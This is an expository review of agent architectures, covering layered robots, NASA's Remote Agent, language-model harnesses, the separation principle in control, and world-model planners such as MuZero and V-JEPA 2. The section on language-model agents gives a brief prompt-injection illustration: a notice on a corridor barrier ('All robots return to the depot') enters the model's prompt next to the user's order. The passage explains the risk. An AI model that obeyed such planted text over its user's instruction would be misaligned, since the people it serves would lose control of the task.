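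In *Entropy, Computing and Rationality*, Pineda (2020) asks what an agent can still do without its upper layers. In the full system, perception interprets observations, and routines called *schemes* turn familiar interpretations directly into intentions to act. If something unexpected happens, thought interrupts the routine. Pineda's example is a householder who finds a puddle coming from the kitchen. Thought first diagnoses the cause, perhaps a tap left on or a broken pipe, then decides what to do, taking the person's values and interests into account, and finally makes a plan, such as turning off the water and calling a plumber.

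An agent without thought and memory can still perceive, follow schemes and improve with training. Pineda gives self-driving cars as an example. The delivery robot with the stored one-third rule also belongs at this level. It can estimate the chance of a barrier and turn back, but it cannot work out why the barrier is there.

The loss of memory also affects interpretation. In Pineda's account, the agent combines a trained perceptual skill with remembered knowledge of how common each event is. Suppose the robot moves to a building where only 2% of blockages are barriers. For a striped shape, the weights are 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 for a barrier and 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 for a trolley, so the probability of a barrier is about 14% and the robot should wait. A robot without memory that was trained in the first building has absorbed the old frequencies and will keep turning back. Someone would have to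 retrain it, but could just tell a robot with memory the new frequencies.

An agent that also lacks interpretation and schemes connects basic observations directly to basic actions. It can react but can hardly learn, and Pineda holds that it cannot communicate, because communication requires interpretation. The robot that turns left at every obstacle is one example.

Pineda denies that either reduced system makes genuine decisions. A running baseball player keeps the ball at a constant angle by speeding up and slowing down in response to what he sees, and saying that he "decides" to speed up is only "a manner of speaking". An explicit decision requires the agent to anticipate the future and apply its knowledge and values to the choice. In the reduced systems, either the scheme alone or nothing comes between interpretation and action.

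Pineda also requires the process that makes the decision to be partly undetermined. Let μᵢ be the number of possible responses to situation i, and n the number of situations. Pineda's measure of a machine's indeterminacy, its computing entropy, is then equivalent to

$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 \mu_i$$

A robot with one response for each of four situations has an entropy of zero. If it chooses at random between waiting and turning back in one of them, its entropy is 0.25. Pineda thinks that genuine decisions need moderate entropy, because too much indeterminacy makes behaviour useless.

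This requirement is hard to reconcile with the account of levels. An ordinary computer has zero entropy, so even the full system would not decide freely if it ran on one. Pineda accepts this and describes the decisions of Golem-III, a robot that runs the whole sequence of diagnosis, decision and planning, as "quite predetermined". But then the reduced systems' inability to decide cannot be due to the missing thought layer. Conversely, choosing between routes at random would raise a reduced robot's entropy without giving it any knowledge or values.

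The first requirement is more useful because it identifies a real difference in what an agent can take into account. Still, not all of Pineda's examples fit. The middle level includes programs that play chess and Go, but the program cited, AlphaZero, plans with an explicit world model by searching through many possible continuations before each move.

### What robot builders kept

Bryson compared four traditions of agent design: behaviour-based robots in the style of Brooks, layered systems, PRS and its relatives, and the architectures Soar and ACT-R, which psychologists use to model human thought. Bryson assumed that features which survive years of use are probably useful, but acknowledged that a useless feature can survive if a popular system happens to include it.

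The traditions started far apart but were converging. Builders of behaviour-based robots began with independent reactions, then added memory and ways to sequence actions. When Soar was applied to changing environments, its programmers found that they had to specify some sequences of actions explicitly. PRS and the three-layer systems had plans from the start, but their designers gave up the idea that a planner should work out every movement. Bryson concludes that a capable agent needs modules, a hierarchy for selecting actions, and a separate process that monitors for sudden dangers and opportunities.

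Dividing the work can make the whole system simpler. Chris Malcolm, describing a robot project from the late 1980s, reported that behaviours that could handle small uncertainties made the planner much simpler and the rest of the robot only slightly more complex. But dividing the world model worked less well. Shakey's builders began with several world models and ended with a single store of observed facts, which the robot checked against new observations before using them in a plan.

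### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let a layered program called the Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a spacecraft built to test new technology. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe its four main parts:

- The *mission manager* stored long-term goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours, and passed the next few days' goals to the planner.
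- The *planner* turned them into a timetable of tasks, which took it 50 to 90 minutes.
- The *executive* broke each task into commands and sent them to the spacecraft's ordinary flight software.
- The *diagnosis module*, called Livingstone, compared the commands with sensor readings, worked out the state of each component and reported it to the executive.

If a component failed, the executive sent Livingstone its requirements, and Livingstone returned a repair one action at a time. If no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and requested a new plan. A delivery robot built this way would hold the order for room 12 in its mission manager. Its planner would schedule the usual corridor, its diagnosis module would report the corridor closed, and its executive would request a new route if the corridor stayed closed after a wait.

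Interpretation and decision were not completely separate even here. In one test, the engineers simulated a thruster valve stuck shut. Livingstone narrowed the fault to one of two valves and recommended a change of control mode that would work whichever one had failed. The module that interpreted the fault therefore also chose the remedy.

A late change to the test shows how engineers can use one function to compensate for another. The Remote Agent normally switched off the camera after use, but the spacecraft team became worried about how this would affect temperatures. The engineers already planned to simulate a camera switch stuck in the "on" position by feeding the program false readings. They extended this fault to cover the whole two-day test, and the Remote Agent never switched the camera off. Its planner could still schedule a shutdown, but the program's false belief that the switch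 was stuck ruled one out.

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the flight did not go entirely to plan. The planner's first search was unfamiliar because the list of asteroids to photograph differed from the one used on the ground, but it still produced a correct plan. The next morning, the Remote Agent failed to stop the ion engine on time because two processes inside the executive were each waiting for the other, which had never happened in thousands of runs on the ground. The controllers ended the test with about 70% of its objectives achieved.

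Three days later, a shorter test achieved the rest. During it, other software failed to confirm that the engine had changed state. The Remote Agent correctly stopped the start-up sequence. Its record of the spacecraft no longer matched the spacecraft's actual state, but the mismatch turned out to be harmless.

The layers' conflicting models of the spacecraft caused problems during development, but they caused neither of the failures in flight. Separate teams built the planner, executive and diagnosis module, and each team wrote its own description of every subsystem. Anyone who wanted a complete account of how the program operated the camera had to ask three people. Bernard and colleagues report that different parts of the models could rest on conflicting assumptions that nobody had written down. Even small changes needed so much checking that the engineers sometimes left a model unchanged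 and prohibited the situation in which the change would matter. Bernard and colleagues suggest that future teams each take one subsystem, such as the camera, and describe it for all three modules.

### Robots with a slow model and a fast model

In 2025, several companies built robots that pair a large, slow neural network with a small, fast one. Some call the fast part System 1 and the slow part System 2, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of human thinking. In Helix, which the company Figure announced that February, a slow model with 7 billion parameters processes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language seven to nine times a second. A fast model with 80 million parameters controls the robot's upper body 200 times a second.

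The slow model in Helix passes the fast one a list of numbers. Figure trained the two together, so an engineer could not easily replace either one alone, as with the delivery robot's jointly trained camera network and route selector. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from the same year, passes words between its models instead. On a similar delivery robot, the reasoning model would receive "take this to room 12", identify the barrier and send the action model an instruction such as "turn round and go to the east corridor". An engineer can read that message and could in principle use a different reasoning model to produce it. The numbers in Helix probably carry more detail, however.

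A comparison by Physical Intelligence, another American company, suggests that readable messages do not make the parts independent. Its 2025 model π0.5 uses one network to write the next step of a household task, such as "pick up the pillow", and then produce the movements. This version performed best. The second-best version was trained to predict such steps but did not write them when it acted. A version without this training did considerably worse, and the worst version used GPT-4, which had not been trained on robot data, to choose the steps.

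GPT-4 had extensive information about bedrooms, but it had not learned which instructions this robot could carry out. The robot also kept most of the benefit of dividing a task into steps when it no longer divided it explicitly. These results come from one company's tests of its own robot, so they do not show that a single network is always better. A reasoning model trained on the same robot's data might have done much better than GPT-4.

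### Agents built around a language model

Software agents now commonly have two parts as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a language model plus a *harness*, a conventional program that controls how the model runs. The harness writes the model's prompt, processes its answers, calls outside tools and keeps track of the state of the task. It repeats a loop of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is finished.

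If a language model directed the delivery robot, the harness would store the order as text. When the robot reached the barrier, the harness would send the model a prompt containing the order and a description of the camera image. If the model requested the east route, the harness would pass the request to the navigation software and include the result in the next prompt. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness determines what earlier information the model can use.

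Although a person can read and edit the goal separately, the model receives it through the same channel as its observations. If the barrier carries a notice saying "All robots return to the depot", that text appears in the prompt along with the user's instruction. The model has to distinguish the instruction from a fact about the corridor, so it must interpret its input correctly to identify its goal.

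A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so on long tasks the harness may have to summarise earlier steps, and a summary can leave out the reason for an order. Suppose the original order was to take the east route because the parcel contains medicine and the west corridor is too hot. A summary that says only "use the east route" is accurate, but if the east route closes, the model lacks the information it needs to avoid the west corridor.

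### Failures at the joints

The same loss can occur in any design that passes orders down. The Remote Agent's executive treated a goal as a state to maintain for a certain time, such as keeping a camera switched on. If the camera went off, the executive switched it on again. Its job was simpler because it did not need information about the purpose, such as photographing an asteroid. But a module without the purpose cannot look for another way to achieve it. The Remote Agent therefore returned to the planner, which had the original goal but needed about an hour to produce a new plan. A robot in a corridor would need faster replanning, or a lower layer with more information about why it was going east.

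Orders can also fail because the upper layer has no name for the required behaviour. Robots built from simple behaviours often do useful things that no single module produces, as when Brooks's robot kept to open space. Bryson reports Malcolm's conclusion that a planner cannot use such behaviour because it can call only on abilities listed in the program.

Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory that collected drink cans, shows how layers can act on conflicting information about the same situation. When Herbert reached for a can, its arm blocked its camera. The grasping behaviour was working correctly, but the searching behaviour no longer detected a can and would have taken over and sent the robot to look for one. Herbert's builders added a timer that silenced the other behaviours during a grasp. Herbert still had no memory of the can, but its modules now acted as if it did. The timer worked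 because the builders knew which behaviour was right, but it would not help if someone had taken the can away.

Shared memory would solve Herbert's problem, but layers with the same information can still propose different actions. Some designers hoped to do without an arbiter to choose between them. Pattie Maes linked behaviours in a network and let activity spread through it until one was strong enough to act. She argued that a hierarchy would make an agent respond too slowly. Toby Tyrrell tested this in a simulation of an animal that had to eat, keep warm, avoid predators, find its way home to sleep, and mate. Every hierarchical design he tried did better than Maes's network, which tended to switch between activities before finishing them.

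Tyrrell's most successful design let all behaviours influence the final choice. Bryson later obtained better results in the same simulation with a simpler method, in which a few top-level drives compete and the highest-priority active drive takes control. Results from one simulated animal don't show which method is better for robots in general, but Bryson's controller makes it clear that the arbiter applies a fixed ranking of what matters most. If escaping predators ranks above eating, the animal leaves its food when a predator appears, even if the feeding behaviour is working perfectly.

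On Deep Space 1, the spacecraft's existing fault protection software acted as an arbiter of this kind from outside the Remote Agent. It watched for many of the same problems as the Remote Agent, which engineers set to respond slightly sooner so that it could try to fix a fault first. If the Remote Agent took too long, the fault protection software would shut it down and deal with the fault itself, whatever the mission manager's goals were.

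## When can interpretation be designed separately from goals and action?

The teams that built the Remote Agent divided the work by function and had to check constantly whether the parts still fitted together. According to the *separation principle* in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines by feedback, two teams can work separately on a certain class of problems and still produce a system that performs as well as any single design could. One team designs an estimator, which works out the machine's state from noisy readings, and the other designs a controller, which turns that estimate into a command.

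The standard version makes four assumptions:

- Linear dynamics: the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the command, plus a random disturbance.
- Gaussian noise: disturbances and sensor errors follow bell curves that do not depend on the state or the command.
- Quadratic cost: the penalty grows with the square of the deviation from the target and the square of the command.
- Shared information: the controller can use every reading, and the estimator receives every command.

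Under these assumptions, the best estimator is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The best controller multiplies the estimate by the same number, called a gain, that it would use if it could observe the state perfectly. The controller can therefore treat its best estimate as if it were the true state, a property called *certainty equivalence*.

### Keeping to the middle of a corridor

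Suppose the delivery robot tries to follow the centre line of a corridor. Let x be its distance from the line in centimetres, u its steering correction, and w the sideways slip of its wheels. A distance sensor gives a reading y with an error v:

$$x' = x + u + w, \qquad y = x + v$$

Here x′ is the distance one step later, and w and v each have variance 1. The goal is to minimise the long-run average of x² + ru², where r sets how much steering effort matters compared with straying from the line.

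The estimator first adds the latest command to its previous estimate, which gives a prediction. It then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading. The fraction it moves, the estimator gain G, depends on how reliable the prediction is compared with the sensor. If the prediction error has variance P and the sensor error has variance V, then

$$G = \frac{P}{P+V}, \qquad P^2 = P + V$$

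The second equation holds once the robot has been running for a while, when each reading removes as much uncertainty as each slip of the wheels adds. For the controller, let K be the total cost, now and later, of each squared centimetre of deviation. The command is −L times the estimate, where

$$L = \frac{K}{K+r}, \qquad K^2 = K + r$$

Both pairs of equations are special cases of the recursions for the general problem in Kreidl (2025), *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information*. The goal, through r, affects only the controller gain, and the sensor noise, V, affects only the estimator gain.

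| | V | r | Estimator gain G | Controller gain L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot | 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Steering matters more | 1 | 2 | 0.618 | 0.5 |
| Noisier sensor | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.618 |

Suppose the original robot predicts that it is exactly on the line, and the sensor then reads 2 cm to the left. The robot's new estimate is 1.24 cm to the left, and it steers 0.76 cm to the right. If its managers raise r to 2, the estimate stays at 1.24 cm, but the robot steers only 0.62 cm. If they install the noisier sensor instead, the estimate drops to 1 cm, and the robot again steers 0.62 cm. These two modified robots would give the same commands in response to any series of readings, although only one has a new goal.

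The two teams can therefore work without knowing each other's figures for r and V, but they need the same model of how the robot moves. If the floor sloped away from the centre so that every deviation doubled at each step, the estimator gain would rise to 0.81 and the controller gain to 1.62. The Remote Agent's teams lacked such a shared model when they each described the spacecraft separately.

The estimator also needs the commands. After steering 0.76 cm to the right from an estimated 1.24 cm to the left, the original robot should predict that it is 0.47 cm to the left. An estimator that did not receive the command would still predict 1.24 cm. It could calculate the command if it stored the controller gain, but that gain depends on r, so changing the goal would then require changing the estimator.

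### Why the cost splits

For the original robot, the average cost per step is

$$1.618 + 2.618\;\mathbb{E}\big[(u + 0.618\,\hat{x})^2\big] + \Sigma$$

where x̂ is the estimate and Σ is the variance of its error just after a reading. The first term is the cost of wheel slip, which neither team can avoid. The second is zero if the controller follows its rule. The third is the price of imperfect sensing, and the Kalman filter brings it down to 0.618. One team can minimise the second term while the other minimises the third, and the total comes to 2.24.

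This works only if the commands do not affect Σ. In the corridor they don't, because a known command moves the robot and the estimate by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. In continuous time, this independence is hard to prove, and *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) reports that early work commonly assumed it without proof. The commands depend on past readings, which in turn depend on past commands, so a proof must rule out the possibility that a nonlinear controller could extract extra information from the readings. The usual step-by-step version avoids this difficulty because it has a delay between reading and command.

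Georgiou and Lindquist prove the principle for controllers whose feedback loop has exactly one solution for every possible course of the noise. Their proof also covers noise with sudden jumps if the estimator computes the exact average of the possible states, which may require a nonlinear calculation. Separation therefore does not always require Gaussian noise, although Gaussian noise makes the estimator simple.

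### Actions that change what the robot can learn

A robot that moves closer to an object usually gets a sharper image of it. The command to move therefore changes both the robot's position and the quality of its next reading, which control theorists call the *dual effect*. *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (Bayer, Ben Naamia and colleagues, 2025) explains that separation fails in such cases because the controller must weigh the immediate penalty of a command against the information it will bring.

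Suppose the delivery robot stops too far from a blockage for its camera to detect stripes, so it must rely on the building's usual 30%. Waiting, the better of its two options, adds 3.7 minutes on average. Driving up to the obstacle would take an extra half-minute and bring the parcel no closer to its destination, but the camera could then detect any stripes. With the camera's report, the average delay falls to about 2.5 minutes, or 3 including the approach, so approaching is the best action. A controller that treated the likeliest obstacle, a trolley, as a certainty would wait instead.

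The benefit of approaching the obstacle depends on the goal. A robot that minimises distance should wait whatever the obstacle is, because waiting never adds more than the detour's 200 metres. A closer look could not change its choice, so it has no reason to approach. Both robots would update their probabilities by the same rule, but they should gather different evidence. Similarly, in Kreidl's example of a machine that may need repair, the operator should never order a diagnostic test in the last period, because no remaining decision could depend on the result.

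Sometimes the goal affects only the choice of sensor. Kreidl considers a linear system whose controller can choose between sensors with different prices and accuracies. The controller gain stays the same, and the designer can schedule all sensor use in advance because the expected size of the estimation error does not depend on the values of the readings. In the corridor, the better sensor leaves an error variance of 0.62 and the noisier one leaves 1, so the better sensor is worth having if it costs less than 0.38 per step. If the managers counted deviations from the line ten times as heavily, it would be worth up to 3.8.

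The problem is harder when steering also makes the sensor more accurate. In a two-step example, Kreidl lets the sensor's noise variance fall from 1 to 1/(1 + cu²) as the command u gets larger. If c is large enough, the controller should push the system off target even when its estimate is exactly on target, because the benefit of a better reading outweighs the disturbance. The best push does not keep growing with c, since a very responsive sensor needs only a small push. The cost can also have two separate low points, one for a push in each direction, so the designer can no longer find the best command by multiplying the estimate by a gain.

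### Commands that blind the sensor

Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, studied a small departure from the standard problem. They kept the linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic cost, but let the command affect the reading:

$$y = (C_0 + C_1 u)\,x + z$$

The numbers C₀ and C₁ describe the sensor, and z is its noise. The observation is *bilinear* because it contains the product of the command and the state. A robot that locates an object by pressing on it has roughly this kind of sensor, since it gets little signal unless it applies some force.

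Sattar and colleagues proved that the standard design is no longer optimal. The best command is not, in general, a fixed multiple of the estimate, even with a constant added. The standard controller does worst when its command makes C₀ + C₁u equal to zero, so the reading is pure noise. If the sensor is otherwise accurate enough, the standard command is then a local maximum of the expected cost, so any small change in either direction would lower it.

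In the one-dimensional example, the standard command is about −0.05. If the sensor gives no information at exactly that command, changing the command by about 0.2 reduces the part of the expected cost that depends on it from about 0.65 to 0.20. A change in either direction works equally well.

They also simulated an object whose position the controller could measure only by applying force. The standard controller reduced its force towards zero near the end of each 100-step run. This did no harm with an ordinary sensor, but with this bilinear sensor the signal faded and the estimates drifted away from the true position. In the extreme case, where C₀ is zero and the controller first estimates that the object is already on target, it never applies any force and so gets no information about the object's position.

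The damage varies between systems. When the command that blinds the sensor is far from the standard command, the standard controller is close to optimal. Another simulated system even performed better with the bilinear sensor than with an ordinary one. The Kalman filter remains the best estimator throughout, provided it uses the value of C₀ + C₁u for the command actually sent. The estimator team could therefore still work without knowing the goal, but the controller team would have to account for how its commands affect the estimator.

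### Two controllers with different information

In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published a counterexample that keeps the linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic cost but drops the shared information. Two controllers act in turn to bring a state to zero. The first observes the state exactly, but the quadratic cost penalizes its move. The second moves without penalty but receives only a noisy reading of the state the first leaves, and the two cannot communicate in any other way.

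In one example, the starting state has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5, and the sensor noise has a variance of 1. The first controller incurs a penalty of 0.04 times the square of its move, and both controllers share a penalty equal to the square of the final deviation. If both use linear rules, the lowest expected total penalty is about 0.96.

A pair of nonlinear controllers does much better. The first moves the state to +5 if it starts above zero and to −5 if it starts below. The second then only has to determine which of the two values the state has, and it can cancel that value almost perfectly because sensor errors are extremely rarely large enough to confuse the two. The expected cost is about 0.40, nearly all of it from the first move.

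The first controller's move thus serves as a message that the second controller has to interpret. If the sensor reads 4.1, the state is almost certainly 5 when the first controller follows the two-value rule, but the best estimate is about 3.9 when it follows a linear rule that leaves the state nearly unchanged. An engineer therefore cannot design the second controller's estimator without knowing how the first controller acts. A layered robot would have the same problem if its layers received different data and could communicate only by moving the robot.

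### One belief state for every goal

When a single controller has access to all the readings, a broader form of separation holds even when there is a dual effect. Kreidl shows that the designer can always divide such a system into an estimator and a controller without loss, as long as the estimator passes on the whole belief state rather than a single best guess.

The rule for updating the belief state b uses the transition probabilities T and the observation probabilities O, but not the reward function R. It uses the robot's last action but not the reason for it. The same exact estimator therefore works for any goal, such as minimising time or minimising distance at a striped obstacle.

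Certainty equivalence is a stronger condition, and it does not hold in the blocked corridor example. When the probability of a barrier is 40%, the obstacle is more likely to be a trolley, but the robot should still take the detour, so the controller needs the probability and not just the more likely identity of the obstacle.

"Any goal" also includes only goals that concern the states in the model. If the robot has to keep a parcel cool, the states must include temperature, not just which corridors are open. They must also include anything in the past that will affect later readings. Kreidl's step-by-step update assumes that sensor noise depends on nothing earlier than the previous step, so if the camera lens stays fogged for several minutes, the fog has to be part of the state.

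This kind of separation does not make the controller easier to design, because the controller needs a command for every possible belief state. In an exact solution, the number of pieces in the cost function generally grows exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead.

### When memory and computing power run short

Suppose the building has 30 corridors, each either open, blocked by a trolley or blocked by a barrier. There are about 200 trillion combinations, and an exact belief state assigns a probability to each. If the corridors were independent, 60 numbers would be enough. But if the building has only one trolley, finding it in one corridor changes the probabilities for all the others. For states that vary continuously, Bayer and colleagues explain that exact planning over beliefs is intractable except in special cases, such as the linear Gaussian one.

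A practical robot therefore has to keep a summary of its belief state, and the best summary depends on the goal. If the robot minimises time, camera software that reports only "closed" or "not closed" should report "closed" once the probability of closure reaches one third. If the managers count every 100 metres as an extra minute, the detour counts as 6 points, while waiting counts as 1 point if a trolley is in the way and 12 if a barrier is. The software should then switch at about 45%.

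With the old cut-off, the software will report "closed" at a probability of 40%, and the robot will turn back and lose 6 points, when waiting would have lost it 5.4 on average. If the software sent the probability itself, the managers could change the goal without changing the software.

Some researchers include the memory limit in the problem from the start. Bayer and colleagues describe work by Tottori and Kobayashi, who look for the best control given a memory of fixed size. Bayer's group also limits memory in its own algorithm, which bases each decision on a window of recent observations. They chose in advance the rule for compressing observations, but point out that a designer could choose the sensing, compression and control together. That would make better use of a small memory, but interpretation would no longer be designed independently.

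### Models that are right where it matters

The same argument applies to world models. Engineers usually train a model to predict what will happen next and then give it to a planner. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity should instead learn a model suited to how the planner will use it.

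Many planners work by repeating a calculation called a Bellman update:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\,v(s')\,\big]$$

The policy π selects the action a in state s, and the model gives the reward r and the probability of each next state s′. The value function v gives the value of s′, and γ discounts that value. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same result for every pairing of a policy with a value function from those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and value functions would work equally well with either model.

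Suppose the east route takes the delivery robot to the stairs with probability 0.25, the lift with probability 0.5 and the loading bay with probability 0.25. The robot then needs another 4 minutes from the stairs, 6 from the lift or 8 from the loading bay, so the three places have values of −4, −6 and −8, and the average is −6. A model in which the robot always arrives at the lift is wrong half the time, but it also gives −6, as does any other model that makes the stairs and the loading bay equally likely.

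Suppose the planner must also serve a second goal, for which the three places are worth −1, −9 and −1. The true average is −5, but the lift-only model gives −9. Only the true probabilities give the right answer for both goals.

Grimm and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Adding policies or value functions can only reduce the set of acceptable models, and once the policies and value functions are varied enough, only the true model is left. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the transition probabilities contain 1,900 numbers that can vary freely. If the policies cover all five actions, each further independent value function lowers by 100 the upper limit on how many numbers can still vary, and 20 functions determine the model completely. This fits with the theorem that general agents contain world models, since an agent with many goals must get many value functions right.

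An agent with few goals can use a much simpler model, but this ties the model to those goals. A value function adds up expected rewards, so an engineer who fits a model to particular value functions also fits it to a particular reward function. The engineer can partly avoid this by fitting the model to every value function the agent can represent. For example, if the agent's value functions can distinguish only between floors of a building, the model only has to predict the right floor.

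To test the idea, Grimm and colleagues collected data from random actions in three small tasks: navigating four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. They trained one set of models by the usual method, which makes the observed transitions as probable as possible, and another by value equivalence. They then limited the models' capacity and compared the resulting policies. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when capacity was most limited. Grimm and colleagues also proved that the usual method can miss a model that would be perfect for planning, even when the agent has enough capacity to represent it.

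### MuZero's model and unfamiliar policies

MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, learns a model of roughly this kind. Its designers trained the model to predict rewards, values and the program's own choice of actions, rather than the next board position or screen image. MuZero plans by searching through these predictions.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a model can evaluate policies other than those that produced its training data. The researchers trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Actions in these versions had no random effects, and the agents could observe everything relevant. The researchers then gave the models sequences of actions and compared each model's predicted total reward with the true total.

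MuZero's models were generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies well, and they became less accurate as the policy moved further from the one that had collected the data. This limited how much MuZero could improve its behaviour by planning, because a policy better than the current one may involve actions for which the model's predictions are poor.

He and colleagues found that another part of MuZero, the *policy network*, reduces the problem. It predicts likely actions, and the search explores these more. They tend to be familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate. Throughout training, agents that planned did substantially better than the policy network alone, although He and colleagues note that the network that estimates values at the end of each search may explain some of the difference.

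The model therefore depends on the policy network to keep the search where the model's predictions are reliable. An engineer who kept the model but installed a policy network that favored different actions could get worse plans, even if the new network performed well on its own. He et al. varied only the policies, so their models still predicted the reward that MuZero had trained them to predict.

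## Can an agent's goal be replaced while the rest stays as it is?

MuZero's model predicts one particular reward, so an engineer would have to retrain the program to change its goal. The delivery robot with an onboard planner needed only a new reward function when its managers changed its goal. Its design is *factored*, meaning that the world model, the planner and the cost, which scores predicted outcomes (lower is better), are separate parts. An engineer can replace any one of these parts in a fully factored agent and keep the other two.

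### LeCun's six modules

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design of this kind for machines that learn. It combined older ideas from optimal control, psychology and machine learning. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules:

- *Perception* estimates the current state of the world.
- The *world model* fills in what perception misses and predicts future states.
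- The *cost* module computes a single number for the agent's "discomfort".
- The *actor* looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost.
- *Short-term memory* stores states and their costs.
- The *configurator* sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

LeCun intended some goals to be fixed. The intrinsic cost, one part of the cost module, is hard-wired and covers such things as damage to the agent. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on the proposal, compares it to basic needs such as hunger. A second part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. New tasks come in through the configurator, which also adjusts perception to pick out what matters for the task. A delivery robot built this way might stop registering the colour of doors when its orders changed from "find the red door" to "find room 12", so a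 new goal would alter its interpretation too. Meta AI listed training the configurator among the unsolved problems.

### Planning towards a photograph

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot controller that Meta researchers built with a simpler version of this design. They trained an encoder on a large collection of videos, then kept it fixed while they trained a world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The training data included no rewards and no record of what each movement was for or whether it had succeeded.

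The operator gives the arm a goal by showing it a photograph of the desired result. The system then works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal image into arrays of numbers, z and z_g.
2. The planner draws several hundred possible actions at random.
3. The world model predicts the encoded image that each action would lead to.
4. The cost is the total difference between that prediction and z_g.
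5. The planner draws new actions close to the best ones and repeats the comparison, ten times in all.
6. The arm carries out the chosen action, the camera takes a new image, and the process starts again.

The planner can also compare sequences of T actions, in which case the arm performs only the first before planning again. The cost of a sequence is

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

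where P is the world model's prediction and s is the position of the arm's gripper. The goal enters this formula only through z_g, so changing the photograph changes the goal and nothing else.

The researchers tested the system on each task ten times in each of two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a network that also accepts a goal image and was trained to imitate recorded movements.

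| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The same trained network did all seven tasks, which is good evidence that its goal can be replaced. But for the last two tasks the researchers supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. They also fixed how many steps the arm spent on each, so they did part of the planning themselves. The extra photographs may be why the arm succeeded more often when it had to place the cup than when it only had to grasp it.

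Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, removed this help. They trained world models of up to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot and gave the planner only a photograph of the final state. On a real arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% of attempts to lift one and 27% of attempts to pick one up and place it. Success generally rose with the size of the world model, and only models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after a grasp. The quality of the world model therefore matters more when the goal is stated only as an end result, because the planner has to discover the intermediate steps.

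A photograph is also an awkward way to state a goal. To make one, Zholus and colleagues moved the robot arm through a set motion and placed the object by hand, so they had to produce the result before they could ask the robot for it. A photograph of a parcel in room 12 also cannot show that the robot should arrive quickly or avoid wet floors on the way.

### When distance to the goal misleads the planner

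Swapping the photograph works only if the robot is making progress whenever its camera image becomes more like the goal image. Suppose a glass partition separates the delivery robot from room 12, and the only door is 20 metres away. From beside the glass, the camera image looks much like the goal image. A planner that considers only a few steps ahead will keep the robot there, because every step towards the door makes the camera image less like the goal image.

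Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, measured this effect in two simulated rooms joined by a doorway. With the ordinary image difference as its cost, a planner moved a ball to its goal in 21 of 25 cases when the goal was in the same room, but only 6 of 25 when it was in the other. They left the encoder and the world model unchanged and trained a small network to adjust the encoded images before the planner compares them. The network learned from the planner's own attempts, which started close to each goal and gradually moved further away. It was trained mainly to treat images from late in a successful attempt as closer to the goal than earlier ones.

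Success across both rooms rose from 54% to 98%, and in a second environment, a U-shaped maze, from 82% to 96%. The tests used goals that were not in the training data, so the goal could still be replaced. But the cost function now contained information about where the ball could travel. When Mylonas and Spyropoulos moved the wall and the doorway, the adjusted cost function ranked pairs of positions in the right order 85.8% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the raw image difference. What it had learned therefore applied, though imperfectly, beyond the original floor plan.

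In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) changed the encoder itself, training it so that the distance between two encoded images approximates the number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other, with distant steps counting for less. Their best version allowed the distance from A to B to differ from the distance from B to A, since going uphill can take more steps than coming down. It raised success from 55% to 71% in a two-room task with small steps, from 89% to 96% with larger steps, and from 54% to 63% in unfamiliar mazes. Also training the encoder to predict future images made the results worse. In these tasks, the best encoder for planning was one designed with the knowledge that the goals would be places to reach.

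A third approach is to ignore part of the encoded image. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) points out that the usual distance measure includes features that carry no information about reaching the goal. It reports that a new measure raised success rates by up to 54.7 percentage points in simple navigation tasks.

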